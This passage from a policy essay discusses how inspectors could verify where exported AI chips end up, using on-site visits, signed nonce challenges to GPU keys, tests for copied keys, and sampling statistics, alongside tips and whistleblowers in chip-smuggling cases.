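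Shavit treats a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit. A seller can respond to a refusal by ending sales, as NVIDIA did, but that doesn't reveal what is in the boxes it has already delivered. A regulator could do more by making access a condition of the export licence.

A manufacturer that inspects its own customers also has a conflict of interest, because finding a violation may end a profitable relationship. In the server case, prosecutors allege that two people at the manufacturer, one of them the senior vice president for business development, worked to remove holds that its compliance team had placed on shipments. NVIDIA knows its hardware better than any government does, so it makes sense for it to help with inspections, but someone with no financial interest in the sales should decide whether the customer has passed.

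### How a key helps an inspector

Inspectors can check chips without keys, but more slowly. If removing a GPU, testing it and putting it back takes 15 minutes, checking all 10,000 in Johor takes 2,500 hours of work. With protected keys, an inspector could connect a laptop to the local network, send every chip a nonce and check 10,000 signatures within minutes. Inspectors would then need to remove only a few GPUs to confirm that the keys are in the right chips.

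Signatures are also more convincing when inspectors are on site. They can disconnect the building from the internet before sending the nonces, so that a chip in Shenzhen can't answer through an ordinary relay. The holder might have hidden a radio link or a private fibre, but the inspectors can search for one and set a short deadline for replies. They could also put a sampled GPU in a shielded box with their own equipment.

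Keys also make double counting easier to detect. If inspectors in Johor and Penang send nonces at the same moment, a chip can answer at only one of the sites. Two answers with the same key mean somebody has copied it. If the visits are on different days, comparing the full lists of public keys reveals any chip that answered at both sites. The comparison covers every chip rather than a sample, so it would find all 500 chips on the night lorry.

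Fleet Intelligence can't check H100s, but an inspector could probably also get signatures from them by restarting some of the servers in confidential-computing mode. A restart interrupts the customer's work, which may be acceptable once a year but not every day.

### Choosing where to inspect

Remote checks can save inspectors a lot of travel. In the earlier example, smugglers had diverted 100 chips out of 10,000, and those 100 were among 595 that had stopped responding. An inspectorate that picks chips at random from the whole fleet must inspect 299 for a 95% chance of finding a diverted chip, but only 17 if it picks from the 595.

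But a smuggler who has copied the keys will make sure that every chip keeps responding. Inspectors who visited only sites with silent chips would never visit the smuggler's site, so they should also spend some of their time on chips that respond. To have a 95% chance of catching copied keys that affect 1% of the responding chips, they would need to check 299 of those too.

Tips can be more useful than either method. Fox reported that agents in the New Jersey case visited the warehouse two days after a tip about pallets of GPUs there, and that an employee of one of the companies later cooperated with them. In the server case, TechRadar reported that the Commerce Department told the manufacturer its customer was diverting orders, and a second audit followed. Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work among six ways for states to check compliance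 with AI agreements. These three need little new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal those people are. They are also among the few ways to find an undeclared data centre, since an inspector can't draw a random sample from chips that aren't on any list.

Inspectors can also improve later remote checks by recording how quickly the chip answers each landmark during their visit, which gives the verifier a baseline from a known location.

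Inspectors can also test for a copied key. An inspector picks a GPU at random, confirms its identity and disconnects its power. A colleague at the regulator's office then sends that chip's usual challenge over the internet. The unpowered chip can't sign anything, so if a valid answer arrives, another device has its key.
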